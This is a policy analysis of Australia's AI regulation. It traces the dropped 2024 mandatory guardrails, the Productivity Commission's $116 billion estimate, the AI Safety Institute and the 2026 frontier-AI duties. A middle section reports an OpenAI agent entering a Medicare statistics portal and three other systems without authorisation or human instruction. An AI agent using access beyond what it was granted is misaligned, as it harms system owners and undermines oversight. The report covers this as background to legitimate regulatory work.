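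In each review, an agency would ask how people use AI in its field, how much risk AI adds, and whether existing law, perhaps with better guidance or enforcement, deals with that risk. The commission thought the content of the guardrails was well suited to voluntary use, and it did not rule out binding versions later. But it wanted evidence of a gap in existing law before the government wrote a new one.

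The Tech Council of Australia, AIIA and the Business Council favoured delaying mandatory rules until the reviews were done. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), several child safety and AI safety groups, and the Governance Institute of Australia opposed the delay. McGrath and Reynolds had cited the Governance Institute in 2024 in favour of adapting existing laws. The Law Council supported the reviews but had reservations about the pause. *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia*, a 2025 article in The Policymaker, warned that delay could expose people and institutions to significant harm.

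The Human Technology Institute proposed a compromise in which a quick, high-level review would run while work on the guardrails continued. The commission replied that the guardrails would then be developed without the findings they needed. The commission's own plan had a bigger timing problem, because the pause could have lasted for years. The plan set no deadline beyond "as soon as possible", and the reviews were to cover most areas of civil and criminal law. By December 2025 the commission could name only three completed reviews, by the health department, the medicines regulator and the Treasury.

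### What the $116 billion measures

The commission's best-known figure was that AI could add $116 billion to Australia's economy over a decade. The commission started from a cautious estimate by the American economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplied the share of economic activity AI would affect by the productivity gain in that part of the economy. It changed two of Acemoglu's assumptions, which it thought were too pessimistic.

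1. **Share of the economy affected.** Both estimates assumed that AI could help with 20% of tasks. Acemoglu expected it to be profitable in 23% of those. The commission raised this to 70%, because computing costs were falling and many firms could buy the same ready-made product. That gives 20% × 70% = 14% of economic activity.
2. **Gain in the affected part.** Both started from a 21.5% saving in labour. The commission assumed that half of uses would also save capital, such as office space and equipment, which raised the average gain to 16.4%.
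3. **Total gain.** Multiplying 14% by 16.4% gives a 2.3% rise in multifactor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital together.
4. **Conversion to dollars.** Dividing by labour's 53% share of income turns 2.3% into a 4.3% rise in labour productivity. Applied to an economy of $2.67 trillion, that is about $116 billion in 2023–24 prices, or $4,400 per person.

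The sum is 4.3% of one year's output, so it is best read as the increase in annual output after ten years rather than a cumulative total. The commission called it a "back of the envelope" estimate. With a productivity gain of 0.5%, near Acemoglu's figure, the estimate falls to $26 billion.

None of these steps includes regulation. The figure is an estimate of the general gain from AI, not of what the guardrails would have cost or what Australia would save by dropping them. To estimate that, the commission would have had to work out how far the rules would reduce the use of AI. By the same method, for instance, the loss would be about $12 billion if the rules cut the profitable share of tasks from 70% to 63%, and the gain would be the same size if greater trust raised the share to 77%. The commission estimated neither effect.

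### From consultation to the National AI Plan

Labor won the May 2025 election, and Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic as the minister responsible. Husic was reportedly dropped because the party's New South Wales branch had too many ministers, though he believed that speaking out on Gaza had also played a part. AI policy does not seem to have been a reason. Husic later criticised the government publicly from the backbench over defence, Gaza and gas taxes.

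The plan for guardrails remained in place for several months after his departure. In August, *AI laws should be a last resort*, published in Information Age, still described the government as preparing to regulate AI, possibly through a dedicated Act and bans on the riskiest uses. When journalists asked about the commission's report, Chalmers promised a "sensible, middle path", according to Shepparton News.

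The government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. It promised to build on Australia's existing laws, which would "remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks", as quoted by the privacy association IAPP. The government would deal with new problems as they arose, with help from the planned AI Safety Institute.

Accounts differ over whether the government had paused the guardrails or abandoned them. In August, the commission had recommended a pause. Goldenfein and two colleagues, including Kimberlee Weatherall, who had been a member of the expert group, wrote that the government had "officially abandoned" the proposals in "a major reversal". In its final report, the commission referred to a "previous proposal" that the government had moved away from, but left open a return to it if the reviews found gaps. "Dropped" seems the fairest word, since the government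 had chosen a different approach and was no longer working towards the mandatory guardrails.

The plan's reliance on existing, technology-neutral law clearly reflects the commission's influence, but only the interim report could have shaped the decision, because the final report came later. It was dated 10 December and, according to Mallesons in *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*, released on 19 December. Conditions abroad had also changed. Canada's AI bill, one of the department's models in 2024, had lapsed before the 2025 Canadian election, and the EU was considering a delay to its own rules for high-risk AI. Goldenfein and colleagues argued that the plan's main goal was commercial, to attract investment in data centres.

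The government gave little explanation for the change. IAPP reported that the web page for the guardrails consultation attributed the new plan partly to feedback on the old one. That does not explain why the new plan treated the existing legal system as a robust foundation when the department had judged it not fit for purpose fifteen months earlier, in September 2024. Goldenfein and colleagues complained that the plan gave few specifics. They would have found the claim about existing law more credible if the government had explained how it would clear its backlog of promised reforms, including those on privacy, consumer protection and automated government decisions.

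Other reactions were more positive. The Group of Eight, which represents leading research universities, praised the plan's breadth. The ACTU had opposed delaying the guardrails but welcomed the plan's promises to workers. Its assistant secretary, Joseph Mitchell, expected the AI Safety Institute to help ensure that products complied with Australian law before they went on sale. Conformity assessments would have played a similar role.

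The Australian Government (2026) responded to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, more than sixteen months after the committee's report. It grouped the recommendations by theme and did not say whether it accepted or rejected the call for an AI Act. It repeated the plan's commitment to existing laws almost word for word and did not mention the mandatory guardrails. It also said that the AI Safety Institute would not be a regulator, so what Mitchell hoped for would have no legal force.

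The response listed some specific measures. The government had clarified that the offence of sharing sexual images without consent covers AI-generated ones, and it had promised a "digital duty of care" requiring technology companies to make their products safer. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act would have to state in their privacy policies how they use personal information in largely automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests. These measures overlap with parts of the guardrails but do not create a general duty to test high-risk AI before its release. The government planned for the AI Safety Institute to monitor the most advanced models and test their safety. It was also considering where further action would be needed as new capabilities emerged.

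## The binding duties announced in 2026 compared with the 2024 guardrails

Less than a year after dropping the mandatory guardrails, the government was planning binding rules again, but for far fewer companies. On 10 November 2026 Anthony Albanese announced six safety and security duties for frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced AI models, and a new regulator to enforce them. None of this is law yet, but the government plans to bring a bill to Parliament in 2027.

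### The AI Safety Institute

The government had offered the AI Safety Institute in place of the guardrails. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, existing regulators would handle any enforcement, with advice from the institute.

Andrew Charlton gave the fullest public account of the institute at a forum in Sydney in July 2026. Kimberlee Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, reported that the institute's tasks were to test new models, help regulators and agencies respond to new risks, and shape safe development and international governance in Australia's interests. The institute had already begun work with the Gradient Institute on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision, and on the risks that arise when these agents interact with each other. With CSIRO, it was studying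 alignment, or how to make AI act in line with its users' values and goals.

Weatherall, who had sat on the expert group, called the institute a "critical step" but asked whether $29.4 million over four years was enough. Britain had allocated about $460 million to its institute in its 2025 spending review, Canada about $50 million over five years, and Singapore about $11 million a year. On these figures, Australia is far behind Britain but closer to Canada, which budgeted about $10 million a year to Australia's $7.4 million and has about 50% more people. Weatherall also cited the US$19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, but testing a model costs much less than building one.

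Besides having limited money, the institute lacked a regulator's powers, so it could not require a company to submit a model for testing or to fix a fault that the tests revealed.

### The Office of AI and the September consultation

The move back towards legislation began with data centres. On 15 July 2026 the government set up an Office of AI to design national AI standards and put them into law. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, the standards would include energy and water requirements for large data centres and strong copyright protections for Australian creators. The office was also to "unlock AI training in Australia", that is, to attract companies to build models there. The published description of its role lists no safety rules for the models themselves.

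State and territory leaders discussed the plan with Albanese in August. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* gave early 2027 as the target for the new laws and recorded that the leaders agreed on the need to manage the data centres' demands on energy, water and land.

Model safety entered the plan in September with *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper on AI infrastructure from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It proposed requirements for large data centres and separate conditions for companies that train AI in Australia. Neely (2026) reported in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that the data centre proposals applied to centres of 30 megawatts or more and that the training conditions included incident reporting for frontier AI. In *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, the journalist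 who writes as cmwlsn (2026) was "pleasantly surprised" that the paper covered safety at all, because experts had been asking for it but the government had barely raised it.

These conditions would apparently not have applied to a company that trained its models in the United States and sold access to Australians, as the best-known frontier AI companies do.

Other ministers were working on AI's effects on consumers and workers. Capital Brief's *Federal government unveils AI safety priorities* listed five priorities from a joint ministerial statement: a digital duty of care, privacy reform, safety at work, consumer protection, and a framework for automated decisions. Several of these overlap with what the guardrails would have covered, but each has its own minister and timetable. The ADM+S Centre responded that overcoming the government's record of delay and fragmentation would "take more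 than a joint press release".

### The Medicare portal incident and the rapid review

In late September Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. White reports in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* that the agent entered the portal on 18 June while researching health statistics. White describes the incident as the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent entering a government website without human instruction. The agent also reached three other systems.

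Albanese called the direct consequences minor, because the agent did not seem to have obtained anyone's personal details. The government complained more about the delay. OpenAI learned of the incident in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, in an email to a general public inbox. The company later apologised, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary inquiry. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) described emails and texts that revealed delays and worries within the government as well.

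The incident more likely explains why the government widened the safety rules and gave them a regulator than it explains the whole return to binding rules. The Office of AI had been preparing legislation since July, and the consultation paper, which proposed incident reporting, was out by 18 September, several days before the public heard about the portal. Officials had received OpenAI's email by then, so it could have influenced the paper.

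The government ordered a rapid review in September. The prime minister's department ran it with the AI Safety Institute, the Office of AI and the main cybersecurity agencies. It produced 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quoted three of the most important:

- **Recommendation 3:** "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would include misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents.
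- **Recommendation 4:** explore ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protections for those who disclose them.
- **Recommendation 8:** consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and a new offence for a company whose model does harm if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

Accepting a recommendation to "consider" something commits the government to very little. Albanese went further on reporting the same day, promising a mandatory duty. Ministers said criminal law needed updating but did not settle what the new offences would be. The fourth and eighth recommendations are also in tension, since a company that fears prosecution has a reason to keep quiet. Any new offence would have to work alongside the protections for disclosure.

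The government published the recommendations but not the review, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the review showed Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". Without the full text, outsiders cannot assess how his claim fits with an incident that the government learned about from the company responsible.

### The six duties and the new regulator

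So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, listed the six duties from a report in the *Australian Financial Review*. Frontier AI companies would have to:

1. keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
2. identify and reduce serious risks from their models
3. notify the government of cybersecurity incidents
4. allow independent assessment of their models
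5. maintain and publish frameworks for safety and security, covering governance, risk management and transparency
6. respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the duties would apply to all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, so they would be much broader than the September conditions on training. Companies would have to report incidents "rapidly", and the regulator could enforce "significant penalties", but the government has not announced a reporting deadline or the size of the penalties.

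Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports officials saying that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. The institute would still not be a regulator, but a regulator could penalise a company that refused to let the institute test a model. This would remove the institute's main weakness and add to its workload. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people qualified to do the testing.

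So wrote that the government had already established the regulator, but the regulator needs legislation first. The government plans to put the duties in the same bill as the rules on data centres and copyright. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government had set no date for introducing the bill. The earlier target of early 2027 may still hold, but a dispute over copyright or electricity could now delay the safety duties too.

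Albanese did not directly answer when journalists asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed rules. The notification duty is the most likely to have applied, because OpenAI knew about the incident for at least ten days before it told the government. Parliament would need to set a deadline before anyone could judge whether that was rapid enough. Judging whether the company's security controls or risk management also fell short would require standards that nobody has written yet.

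### Which guardrails have a counterpart

The table compares the two schemes. The numbers in brackets are those of the 2024 guardrails.

| | 2024 mandatory guardrails | Duties announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and deployers | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| What triggers the duties | A high-risk use, or any general-purpose model | Developing one of the most advanced models |
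| Accountability (1) | Published governance policies | Yes: published safety and security frameworks |
| Risk management (2) | Risks of the system and its use | Yes, for serious risks from models |
| Data and security (3) | Data quality, data origin and security | In part: security controls |
| Testing and monitoring (4) | Tests before release, monitoring afterwards | In part: independent assessment |
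| Human oversight (5) | People able to understand the system and step in | No counterpart |
| Informing people (6) | Notice of AI decisions and AI-generated content | No counterpart |
| Challenge (7) | A way to contest a result | No counterpart |
| Sharing information (8) | Between developers and deployers | In part: incident reports to the government |
| Records (9) | Documents on design, testing and use | No counterpart listed |
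| Conformity assessment (10) | A pass and a certificate before release | In part: independent assessment |

Two of the ten 2024 guardrails have a clear counterpart among the duties announced in 2026, four have a partial one and four have none. The count could change when the government publishes a bill, since a duty to manage serious risks might well include testing and record-keeping.

The 2026 plan's independent assessment has less in common with the 2024 plan's conformity assessment than it appears to. The 2026 plan would require a company to let the institute examine its model, but it is unclear whether this would happen before release or what would follow from a bad result. However, the tester would be a government body, while the 2024 plan might have let developers assess themselves.

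The new plan is also stricter about incident reporting. The guardrails would have made deployers report incidents to developers, but they included no general duty to tell the government. That omission matters because a developer can know about an incident when the government does not, as happened in June.

The definition of a frontier AI company clearly excludes the Reserve Bank's flower classifier. But what counts as "most advanced" will keep changing, so the bill will need a test that companies can use to determine whether they qualify. It will also have to deal with foreign developers that release their models for anyone to download and have no business in Australia to penalise.

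### Deployers, notice and the right to challenge

The supermarket chain that uses a tool to rank job applicants would have no duties under the November plan, because it deploys AI and does not develop frontier models. The software firm that sold it the tool would have none either. If the firm had built the tool on a frontier company's model, that company would have to manage serious risks from the model, but these would probably not include bias in one employer's hiring. A rejected applicant would gain no right to know that AI was involved and no new way to contest the result.

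The Privacy Act rule on automated decisions, which takes effect on 10 December 2026, will fill a small part of this gap. It covers decisions that a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, if they could significantly affect people. Neely noted that the privacy regulator reads this broadly and that human review of the program's output does not exempt a decision. The chain would therefore probably have to disclose its ranking tool even if a recruiter looked at every application. The 2024 guardrails might not have applied in that case.

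However, the chain would only have to disclose this in its privacy policy, which few applicants will read before they apply. The sixth guardrail would have required it to tell applicants directly. The new privacy rule also does not require the chain to test the tool or hear complaints about its ranking. The planned framework for automated decisions might impose these duties, but the government is still developing it.

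The digital duty of care targets different harms. Much of the protection under the Online Safety Act depends on users' complaints. Gadens' *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities* explained that a duty of care would make companies assess and reduce risks before harm occurred, the preventive approach the department wanted in 2024. The duty could matter a great deal for chatbots that encourage vulnerable teenagers to harm themselves, or for apps that make fake sexual images. It is much less likely to help someone rejected by an algorithm for a job or a loan.

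The government has released draft bills on the duty of care and further privacy reform, but neither is law. Gadens expected the privacy changes to strengthen the rules on consent and how organisations collect and use personal information. Together with the frontier duties, these measures come closest to the department's 2024 option of amending existing laws one by one, with a narrow new law added for the largest developers. Neely warned company directors that because each measure in a piecemeal system looks narrow, the system as a whole never seems urgent.

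### Grave risks and everyday ones

There is a good case for starting with frontier companies. Their models can cause harm in any sector, and field-by-field reviews of the law were likely to miss them. The Medicare incident gave the government the kind of evidence the Productivity Commission had wanted before any new law. The costs to the economy should also be low, because the duties would fall on a few very large companies and not on ordinary businesses. OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation.

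The commission might still not approve of the result. It had objected that the guardrails could cover tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the companies that make those tools are now the main targets.

The opposing case is that the November duties would not have prevented any of the harms the department cited in 2024, such as biased hiring software and a wrongful arrest. None of those harms required a frontier model. The ADM+S Centre pointed out that the abandoned proposal would have brought basic fairness, accountability and transparency to high-impact uses across the economy. For most of those uses, Australians still depend on laws that the department had judged inadequate.

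Both arguments can be right, because they are about different harms. The frontier duties do not stop the government from regulating hiring tools later, and they would be worth having even if it never did. Critics object to treating these duties as a replacement for the guardrails, and here they have the stronger argument, because the November plan does almost nothing about the decisions that employers, banks and government agencies make with AI.

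It is also uncertain whether Australia can enforce the duties. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed them but told the *Australian Financial Review* that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, above all by attracting companies to train models in the country. This probably overstates the problem, because a country can set conditions on products sold to its citizens wherever they are made. But the first duty covers security during development, and an Australian regulator would find it hard to inspect work done in California. Arabia saw the current copyright rules as the main barrier to training models in Australia. This is awkward for the government, which has promised creators strong protection in the same bill.

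Responding to the November announcement, former expert group member Toby Walsh said that AI companies were so wealthy that it was "almost impossible to fine them enough", and that the people in charge of them should be criminally liable. The review's suggested offence of failing to prevent harm would not make those people liable, because it is directed at the company. The review also suggested criminal penalties for the worst breaches, which might apply to executives, depending on how the government drafts them.
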